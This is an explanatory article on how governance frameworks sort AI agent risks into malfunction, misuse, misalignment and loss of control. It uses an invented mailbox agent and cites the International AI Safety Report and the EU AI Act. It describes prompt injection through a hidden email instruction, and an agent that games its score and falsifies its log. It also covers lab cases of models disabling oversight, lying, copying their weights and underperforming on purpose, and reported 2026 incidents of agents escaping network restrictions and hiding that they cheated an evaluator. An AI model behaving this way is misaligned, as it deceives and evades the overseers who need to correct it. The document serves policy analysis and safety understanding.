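# How AI governance frameworks sort the risks of AI agents into malfunction, misuse and loss of control

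## The ways an AI agent can cause harm, and how they are told apart

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it plan and take actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human supervision. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written frameworks for managing the harm agents can do, and most begin by sorting that harm into kinds. Broadly, an agent can fail at its job, someone can use it to cause harm, or it can pursue something nobody asked for, perhaps until people can no longer stop it. The frameworks define these kinds differently, so the same event can be classified differently and lead to different duties depending on the framework.

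The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and on its own only produces more text. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe the parts that turn it into an agent: modules that take in web pages, files and the output of other programs, modules that operate tools, and a memory that carries over between steps. The model then works in a loop, reading the current state, picking an action and seeing what changed before picking the next one.

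A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only once somebody believes it and acts on it, but an agent's error is often itself an action. Li and colleagues point out that a company can filter a harmful sentence before it reaches a reader, but no filter can restore a file that an agent has already deleted or reverse a payment it has already sent. Errors also compound, since each step starts from the result of the last. Before today's agents existed, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contrasted systems that only make recommendations to people with machines that run industrial processes, which can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct.

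### One empty mailbox, four causes

Take an invented example. A company gives an agent access to its customer-service mailbox, with the job of keeping it in order. One Monday the mailbox is empty and the messages are gone. Any of these histories could lie behind it:

- (a) An employee asked the agent to clear out old newsletters. It misread the request and deleted everything.
- (b) An employee with a grudge ordered the agent to delete the mailbox, and it did.
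- (c) A stranger sent the company an email containing a hidden line that told the agent to delete all messages. The agent read the email in the course of its work and followed the line.
- (d) In training, the developer had scored the agent on how few messages remained at the end of the day. It had learned that an empty mailbox scores well, so it emptied this one and then wrote in its log that it had answered every message.

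The misread request is a malfunction. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. Some frameworks also count misalignment as a malfunction, so a narrower term, pure malfunction, is useful for failures that have nothing to do with the agent's goals. Most are mundane errors, such as passing the wrong argument to a tool so that an email goes to the wrong person. In ToolEmu, a 2024 test cited by Li and colleagues, even the safest agent failed in its use of tools 23.9% of the time. Agents have since become more reliable, so that rate is out of date, but they still make errors of this type on complex tasks.

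Some malfunctions look deliberate. When a long task fills an agent's working memory, software condenses the record to make room, and an instruction such as "confirm before acting" can drop out of the summary. The agent then exceeds a limit that its user clearly set. An observer might take this for defiance, though no attacker or hidden goal is involved.

The employee with a grudge committed misuse, which means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The agent may have been working properly, since it did what its user told it to. The obvious safeguard is for the agent to refuse, but in AgentHarm, another test that Li and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-4o (a 2024 model) completed 48% to 55% of harmful tasks without any trick to get around its safeguards.

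The stranger's email is a case of hijacking, in which an outsider redirects someone else's agent. The usual method is prompt injection, planting instructions in material that the agent will read. It works because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it reads as text, and can confuse the two. Hijacking is partly misuse, since a person intends harm, and partly malfunction, since the agent acts against its own user.

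The scoring problem is an example of misalignment, a tendency of an AI system to act on goals that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend. Here it arose through specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal terms of its score but defeats the purpose. (Researchers usually call this reward hacking when it happens in training or testing.) Misalignment can also arise when the scoring is sound. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was the wrong one, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The mailbox agent could have gone wrong this way if every message in its training had been junk and it had learned to delete all messages, when the developer wanted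 it to delete only junk.

The false log matters separately from the deletion. Li and colleagues put specification gaming in one category and group strategic deception of overseers with resistance to shutdown in another, because an agent that conceals its actions is working against the people who might correct it. The Monday morning incident falls under both categories.

### Loss of control is an outcome

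Malfunction, misuse, hijacking and misalignment explain why something happened, whereas loss of control describes the state people are left in afterwards. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. None of the four histories meets that definition, because the company can cut off the agent's access on Monday morning and restore the messages from a backup, if it has one.

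If the agent had copied itself to other servers and locked the administrators out, the result would be loss of control, which could have several causes. A misaligned agent might do this to keep pursuing its goal. Bengio and colleagues say a person could also design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. The cause would then be misuse, though the result would still be loss of control. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive form, in which society relies so heavily on AI for decisions that human control erodes without any system resisting it.

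A list that puts loss of control beside misuse and malfunction mixes an outcome with its causes, so its entries will overlap. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a government may well want a plan for loss of control whatever its cause. But an event can then belong in two categories, and a framework needs a rule for which takes priority or has to accept both. Bengio and colleagues put loss of control under malfunctions, a category they list alongside malicious use and systemic risks (broad social effects such as job losses).

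### Two traditions of sorting

Researchers mostly agree about misuse but disagree about misalignment, especially about whether an agent that games its score belongs in the same category as one that misreads its instructions.

Amodei and colleagues group them together as accidents. They define an accident as any case where the designer had an objective or task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They then sort accidents by where in the design process the problem began. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, so the system extrapolates badly from the few checks it gets. Or the objective may be fine, but the system learned from poor data or used a model too simple to learn well.

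Amodei and colleagues use an office-cleaning robot as their running example. If the robot is rewarded for an office free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so that it finds none, which is the mailbox agent's trick without the false log. If it is rewarded only for speed, it might knock over a vase in its way, because its objective doesn't mention vases. They chose everyday examples because public discussion at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and they thought it more productive to frame the risk as a practical problem in machine learning.

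Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, kept the broad accident class, defined as harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and set misuse beside it. They argued that both labels focus attention on the last step in the events leading to harm, so they added a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and competition around a technology. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident, but calling it one directed attention to fixing the vision system instead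 of the pressures that led engineers to turn off the braking. The invented company might likewise have removed a confirmation step because it made the agent slow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes a similar criticism, and matches three of the 2016 problems to real-world cases to look for what such schemes leave out.

People also disagree about what the word "accident" implies about blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed catastrophes caused by negligence, which nobody intends, somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that with a deployed product "accident" sounds to him more like an accusation, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah seems right about products, but the disagreement is a reason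 not to infer innocence or guilt from the label.

Shah is also the first-named author of the paper that best represents the other tradition, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It sets out Google DeepMind's plans for AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks, and it uses four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. What the earlier writers called accidents is mostly split between misalignment, in which the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and mistakes, in which it does not know that its output will lead to such harm.

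They define "knowing" broadly enough to apply to a machine. A model counts as knowing if the reason for its harmful output was intrinsic, meaning present in the model or its training, rather than extrinsic, meaning present only in surroundings the model had no information about. A model that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. The model need not be able to state an intrinsic reason, as long as researchers could in principle detect that reason in the model's internal activity. By this test, a loan-scoring system that marks down minority applicants is misaligned, and so is a chatbot that tends to agree with its user, though neither is plotting anything.

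Even the misread request is then hard to classify. If "old newsletters" has a special meaning at this company and nobody told the agent, the reason was extrinsic and the deletion was a mistake. But the reason was intrinsic if training had rewarded the agent for guessing when it should have asked, and on a strict reading this is misalignment. The two traditions classify the four histories roughly as follows.

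| Why the mailbox is empty | Cause | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a request | Pure malfunction | Accident | Mistake, unless the reason lies in the model |
| A user ordered the deletion out of malice | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| A hidden instruction redirected the agent | Hijacking | Misuse by the sender, and also unintended behaviour | Misuse, if the sender counts as a user |
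| The agent gamed its score and hid it | Misalignment | Accident | Misalignment |

Shah and colleagues write that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. They chose the areas to group harms that call for similar remedies, which is the best argument for separating misalignment from mistakes. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but greater capability may worsen misalignment. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they get. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as a separate check on each action before it takes effect. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight in training and, in case that fails,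 controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider.

The older scheme, however, is much easier to apply. Anyone who knows what the designer wanted can recognise an accident, while telling a mistake from misalignment may require looking inside the model, and methods for doing that are still imperfect. The DeepMind split seems better for choosing a remedy, but applying it in the first hours after an incident requires knowledge that nobody is likely to have.

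In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union named "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as possible sources of substantial risk from the most capable models. This wording pairs misuse, which is a cause, with problems of control, which are closer to an outcome and which it ties to alignment. The word "unintended" is closer to the accident tradition. The sentence doesn't clearly cover pure malfunction, although the next lines mention harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories also accepted that countries might classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, and countries have since done so.

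### What depends on the label

Who has to act depends on how the harm is classified. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that calling something misuse draws attention to a malicious person's motives and access, while calling it an accident draws attention to an engineer's care and competence. At the invented company, the employee with a grudge is a matter for managers and perhaps the police. The company and its supplier must respond to the hidden instruction by stopping the agent from treating incoming mail as orders. The gamed score is the developer's problem. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the model itself, so every other customer with the same model may have an agent that behaves the same way.

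The timing of safety checks also depends on the kind of harm. Developers can find many mistakes by releasing a system in stages, starting where errors do little damage. That works less well for an agent that hides what it does. Testing before release does not fully solve this problem either, because Bengio and colleagues report that some models can now tell a test from real use. Good results on one kind of harm also do not show that a model is safe from the others. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four tests covering harmful requests, prompt injection and goal misalignment, and found no evidence that the models kept the same ranking from test to test. Their measure of agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.10. Four tests are too few to show that the kinds of harm are unrelated, but a developer who has tested only for misuse has little reason to assume that a model is safe in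 other ways.

Finally, the label can determine what an organisation should report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), is voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. One of its ten practices is notifying the government. The guidance concerns "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that breach the operator's policies, controls or security measures without direction from the operator or an adversary. The hidden email and the malicious order therefore fall outside the definition. The misreading and the gamed score could both fall inside it, if the deletion was significant and broke a company rule. To tell these cases apart, the company has to reconstruct what the agent read, what its users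 asked for and what the agent did. If the agent gamed its score, the log will be misleading.

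## The International AI Safety Report: loss of control as a kind of malfunction

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, whose participants wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what harm it might cause. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Governments nominated some of the advisers, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations and its categories impose no duties, though its intended readers include the officials who create such duties.

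Those officials face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. The second edition therefore concentrates on "emerging risks" that arise with the most capable systems, where evidence is most limited. The first edition, published in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

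Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use takes in AI-generated content for scams and other crimes, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions comprise reliability challenges and loss of control. Systemic risks, as they use the term, come from the widespread use of capable AI across society, and the second edition covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. (EU law gives "systemic risk" a different meaning.)

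Most harms are easy to sort this way. A fraudster who uses AI to write scam messages has used it maliciously, and a system that invents a court case has malfunctioned. A fall in demand for junior writers is systemic even if every system works perfectly. Loss of control is harder to place because it is defined by how bad the situation has become, whatever the cause.

### What counts as a reliability problem

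Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intends. This broad definition covers any departure from that intention, whatever the cause, so it applies equally to a chatbot that gets a date wrong and an agent that wipes a server. They group the documented failures as follows, with the last two kinds specific to agents.

| Kind of failure | Where it occurs | One documented example |
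|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (presenting false information as fact) | Any AI system | A legal brief cited precedents that do not exist |
| Basic reasoning failure | Any AI system | A model could not infer a simple causal relationship |
| Failure on unfamiliar inputs | Any AI system | A classifier mislabelled images when the lighting or background changed |
| Tool-use failure | AI agents | An agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside company's tool |
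| Miscoordination and conflict | Groups of agents | Agents mismanaged a shared resource because individual incentives conflicted with the common good |

The first four rows describe pure malfunctions, like the one in which the agent misread its instructions and emptied the mailbox. The fifth is a little different because each agent may do exactly what its own user wants, and the failure is visible only in the group as a whole. It is then unclear whose intention the agents have failed to meet.

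Groups of agents can also fail in more ordinary ways. Bengio and colleagues describe a research system in which a lead agent breaks a question into parts and hands each part to another agent. An early mistake can pass from one agent to the next, and agents built on the same underlying model may all make the same mistake. When they wrote, there was little evidence of such failures in systems that people were using.

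The International AI Safety Report discusses prompt injection, the usual means of hijacking, in a boxed note inside the reliability section. It explains that the section is about unintended failures, but that an attacker can also cause a failure on purpose. It refers readers to the section on cyberattacks, which comes under malicious use, for more on attacks against AI systems. Hijacking therefore appears in two of the report's categories. This seems reasonable in a scientific review, since hijacking has features of both. A reporting law would need to be more definite, because a company has to know whether it must report an event.

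### Severity separates loss of control from unreliability

The International AI Safety Report reserves "loss of control" for particularly severe scenarios, so misaligned behaviour alone does not qualify. It contrasts these scenarios with present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended or undesirable ways, which it covers in its section on reliability. One of its examples is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. The report calls the chatbot misaligned, in the sense that nobody intended it to produce such messages. But its developer could still change it or turn it off, so nobody had lost control by the report's definition.

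When an agent acts against its developer's or user's intentions, the event is a loss of control if the agent now operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Otherwise, it is a reliability problem. The agent's goal makes no difference at this step, so the mailbox agent that gamed its score and falsified its log falls into the same category as the one that misunderstood the word "newsletters".

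The word "anyone" makes the test strict. If a company can't stop its own agent, but the firm that owns the servers can switch them off without much expense or disruption, someone still has control.

There is a good case for drawing the line here. Investigators often don't need to know an agent's goals to establish whether people can stop it. The Google DeepMind scheme, which separates misalignment from mistakes, may require them to look inside the model. A high bar also keeps the term "loss of control" from covering every agent that ignores an instruction, which would make it much less useful for planning for a catastrophe.

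The approach also has drawbacks. People may not know during an incident how hard it will be to regain control, so the category can remain uncertain until the incident is over. The category also depends on the people involved, not just the agent. The same agent, doing the same things, might be easy to stop at a company that can cancel all its passwords at once and very hard to stop at one that has lost track of them.

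A more practical problem is that the report doesn't clearly place misaligned behaviour in either category. By definition, today's cases belong with reliability, but none of the failures in the table above is an agent gaming its score or deceiving its overseers. Bengio and colleagues discuss the evidence on both in the loss of control section, as early signs of something worse. They divide the remedies in the same way. For reliability, they suggest measures such as letting a model look up facts in a database, testing a system in an isolated environment and monitoring its tool use. Under loss of control, they discuss methods for finding misalignment, such as examining a model's internal workings or using some AI systems to oversee others. A company whose agent games its score has a reliability problem by this classification, but would find most of the relevant advice under loss of control.

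### Loss of control without a malfunction

Loss of control does not always fit under malfunctions either, since a person could deliberately direct a system to undermine human control. Besides malice, Bengio and colleagues mention sympathy as a motive, because some people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons. It is very uncertain how common such motives are and whether people who have them could direct future systems in this way. But if a developer built a system to escape control and it did, the system would have worked as intended. This would be misuse, and it would not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of a malfunction.

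The International AI Safety Report treats misalignment as the more common concern, which probably explains why it classes loss of control as a malfunction. It separates out passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance on AI. A footnote refers readers to the section on human autonomy, under systemic risks, for similar scenarios. What people ordinarily mean by losing control of AI can therefore fall under any of the report's main categories, as misuse if someone directed the system, malfunction if the system was misaligned, or systemic risk if society gradually handed over its decisions.

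The definition has changed slightly. In the 2025 edition, loss of control meant that AI systems operated outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The executive summary of the 2026 edition keeps this phrase, but the chapter on the subject replaces it with "extremely costly or impossible". An event can fit one wording and not the other. If an agent had spread through a country's data centres and engineers knew they could remove it by shutting them all down for a month, the older wording arguably wouldn't apply, because the path would be clear, but the newer wording would, because taking it would be extremely costly. If engineers instead had no idea how to stop an agent until someone found, a day later, that cancelling a single password was enough, there would have been no clear path during that day, even though regaining control turned out to be easy. The older wording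 is easier to apply during an event, but the newer one seems better for judging it afterwards.

### The three conditions

Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require AI systems to have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity.

Experts do not agree on exactly which capabilities would be enough. The report's list, which is not meant to be complete, includes:

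- pursuing long-term goals autonomously in spite of obstacles
- deceiving people
- working out what people believe and want
- knowing facts about itself and its situation, such as whether it is in a test
- evading oversight
- persuading people to act
- making and maintaining copies of itself

Bengio and colleagues define all of these by a system's outputs and their effects. Deception, for instance, is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. An agent can meet this definition whether or not it has inner experience, so assessors don't need to decide whether it is conscious.

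The report's evidence on these capabilities came mostly from laboratory experiments. In one set, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when it had the chance. In other experiments, models did worse than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

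These results are better evidence of capability than of propensity. Telling a model to succeed at all costs comes close to asking it to misbehave, and a model that responds by switching off its monitor may never do so in ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues explain how training could produce a harmful propensity without such an instruction. In one example of specification gaming, developers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers, so the evaluators' approval served as the score. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers became no more accurate.

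The third condition, the deployment environment, depends on where people choose to use an agent. Bengio and colleagues divide it into criticality (how important the surrounding systems are), access (what the agent can reach, such as the internet or cloud computers) and permissions (what it may do there, such as run code or make payments). The mailbox agent can only reach and delete some email, so the harm it can do is limited, but an agent that manages a company's cloud computers might be able to create new ones and copy itself to them. Businesses have reasons to grant more access than is wise, since safeguards take time and money and a competitor may be moving faster.

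This kind of loss of control requires all three conditions, so removing any one of them should prevent it. The developer shapes what a model can do and what it tends to do, while the organisation that uses the agent usually decides what it can access. This breakdown is more useful for deciding who should act than the label "malfunction", which suggests that the product is at fault.

The conditions also help to explain why experts disagree. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others don't, because they expect either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment, without taking a side or offering a probability. All three conditions must hold together for loss of control to occur,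 so a sceptic need only expect one to fail. Someone can think the combination unlikely and still worry, since a small chance of a very severe outcome can be enough to justify preparing for it. The claim that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour is the hardest to settle by testing, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

### What 2026 changed

Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence from before December 2025. By then, agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and businesses were using many more agents. When a moderator at a February 2026 session asked Bengio what had changed between the editions, he singled out agents that run for long periods, hold passwords, use the internet and interact with one another, all with less human oversight (Digital Watch, *AI Safety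 at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026).

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the team was publishing shorter Key Updates between editions because a yearly report was too slow. The first appeared in October 2025. The second, on risk management and technical safeguards, followed in November, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Both came out before the second edition, so they can't correct its account of agents in 2026.

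Some of the report needs correcting. A heading in the loss of control section reads that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible", and the text below it describes agents that reliably fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress. This is no longer true. In July 2026, a separate panel of 40 scientists and other experts, set up by the UN General Assembly, published its first report. Business Standard (2026) reported the panel's finding that AI's task complexity was doubling every four to seven months, which could allow systems to complete work that takes people days or weeks. Bengio and colleagues had found that the length of tasks agents can handle had doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the starting figure by about 11, while every four months multiplies it by 64. The remark in the reliability section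 that agents could not yet plan and book travel is also out of date.

The statement that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of the dangerous capabilities, in specific laboratory settings, is also out of date. According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026. They communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure internal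 environment and hacked into companies.

This is much stronger evidence of propensity than the laboratory studies, because nobody had told the agents to cheat the evaluator or hide the cheating. Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he argued that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system rather than a laboratory. These are the February report's three conditions, slightly reworded.

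Some of the February report still holds. The UN panel's summary of the incident describes intrusion, coordination and concealment, but no agent copying its own weights to new servers, a step that would make an agent especially hard to stop. But the February evidence on that step is old. The test scores that Bengio and colleagues present come from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which much more capable models have since replaced. Their statement that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks" is now in dispute. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it finds that stopping the incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents today. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes a similar line from the panel's July report: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions."

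The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also sets a lower threshold for loss of control than the February report. Under its definition, people have lost control of an autonomous system once they can no longer reliably steer it, limit it or shut it down, which is closer to the wording in the EU's Code of Practice. By the February definition, the OpenAI incident was a reliability problem, since people stopped the activity and nothing suggests that doing so was extremely costly. Because the panel's definition requires control to be reliable, one could argue that OpenAI had lost control of its agents for as long as it could not count on its restrictions to hold. The panel itself is more cautious, and calls the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control.

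Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats the incident mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, when it was a failure of corporate oversight. In their view, this presents a company's misbehaviour as a technical mystery and sidelines corporate liability, a remedy that already exists. The criticism is partly fair, although the panel does give overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. The three conditions allow for both explanations. OpenAI was responsible for the environment, and better containment might have kept its agents out of Hugging Face's systems. But poor containment doesn't explain why the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

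Bengio has since grouped the risks differently. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, names catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the global threats that call for international cooperation. Loss of control is a separate item in this list, which has no malfunction category. Speaking in a personal capacity, Bengio could also make the recommendations that the February report avoids, including licences for the most capable AI, compulsory liability insurance and a common definition of an AI incident.

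## The EU AI Act: product safety for systems, loss of control for the largest models

Overlapping categories do little harm in the International AI Safety Report because they impose no duties. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in July 2026, is a law, and a company that neglects the duties of its category risks a fine. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The duties depend mainly on what a system is for and how powerful its model is, and there are no separate sets of rules for malfunction, misuse and misalignment.

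The Act has no separate category for agents either. The European Commission writes in its FAQ that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and the model together with its tools and interface forms an AI system. One agent can therefore come under two sets of rules, which often bind different companies. If a start-up builds a mailbox agent on a model from OpenAI, the start-up is the provider of the system and OpenAI is the provider of the model. The company that uses the agent on its own mailbox is the deployer.

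### What the system is for

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems must meet detailed safety requirements, and users of some others, including chatbots, must be told that they are dealing with AI. All other systems carry almost no duties. When preparing its proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would be in this last group.

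A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. In both cases, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

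Providers therefore have considerable influence over how their systems are classified. The same software is not high-risk when sold as an agent for answering customer complaints but is high-risk when sold for screening job applications. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system.

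A customer can also change a system's purpose. Under Article 25, a company that assigns a general office agent to rank job applicants counts as the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. This rule works well enough when a manager decides on the new use. It is less clear how it applies when someone tells an agent to "deal with the inbox" and the agent finds job applications there and rejects half of them. The agent is then doing something the law treats as high-risk, but nobody knowingly gave it that purpose. Older software rarely raised this problem because it could do only what somebody had built it to do.

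The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treat several agents and the decision-making system they pass information to as one system, according to WSGR Data Advisor. A provider could not avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into one agent that reads applications, another that checks references and a third that scores the results. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that human involvement does not change the classification, so a hiring agent remains high-risk even if an employee approves each rejection.

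The draft is more lenient about predictable misuse, which does not by itself count as part of a system's intended purpose. If a provider knows that some customers will use its general agent for hiring, that alone does not make the agent high-risk. Providers must plan for such misuse only when their systems are already high-risk. The Act is thus strictest about unexpected uses of systems whose main use the EU already considers sensitive, and does little about general agents, whose uses are the hardest to predict.

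### How the high-risk requirements deal with each cause

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when used as intended. It then estimates the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", considers what it learns from monitoring the system after sale, and adopts measures in response. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or the information it gives customers.

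The Act uses "misuse" more broadly than most discussions of AI risk, where the word implies an intention to cause harm. Article 3 covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A teacher who lets an exam-marking agent decide which pupils to expel has misused it in this sense, even if the teacher means well. A pupil who bribes a clerk to have the agent change a mark may also have caused a foreseeable misuse. The reference to other AI systems is relevant to agents because another company's agent might draw them into a task that nobody planned.

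Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This covers most pure malfunctions. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use or output by exploiting their weaknesses. The article mentions corrupted training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in an email that redirects an agent seems to fit the general wording easily.

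Article 14 covers human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The measures should match the system's autonomy, so an agent that acts by itself for hours needs stricter oversight than an agent that drafts letters for approval.

These powers are most useful when the system produces a recommendation and a person has time to consider it. If an agent can delete a thousand records in a few seconds, a stop button helps little. Its provider would do better to require approval before certain actions, limit what the agent can access, or delay deletions for a day. Article 14 allows all of these because it describes what overseers must be able to do without prescribing how.

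Article 9 covers a risk whatever its cause, so a provider that can foresee its agent gaming a score has to respond, even though none of these requirements mentions misalignment. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, providers of similar agents would struggle to argue that an agent going beyond its instructions was unforeseeable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, also lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, alongside bias, poor accuracy and attacks by third parties. That phrase seems broad enough to include an agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

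Deception is harder to fit in. Article 14 relies on overseers noticing anomalies, which an agent may hide by writing a false log. Article 12 helps a little by requiring that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically. If the surrounding software keeps that record, the agent has less opportunity to falsify it. Even an accurate record of the agent's actions might leave investigators unsure why it took them.

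The Act distinguishes intended from unintended harm most explicitly outside its high-risk rules, in a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the Digital Omnibus, a user breaks it only by acting for the purpose of producing such material, so accidental generation doesn't count. A provider can break it without that purpose if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it, including measures against foreseeable misuse. The ban shows that the EU can write rules that depend on intention and cover general-purpose tools, at least for a narrowly defined harm.

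### A serious incident depends on the harm

Once something has gone wrong, the main question is whether it counts as a serious incident. Under Article 3(49), the term covers "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
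- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the law. Providers must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of the law that harms people across several EU countries. The first report can be incomplete.

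The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This matters for agents because a company that quickly retrains a misbehaving agent, or clears its memory, may destroy the best evidence of whether the agent was confused, hijacked or misaligned.

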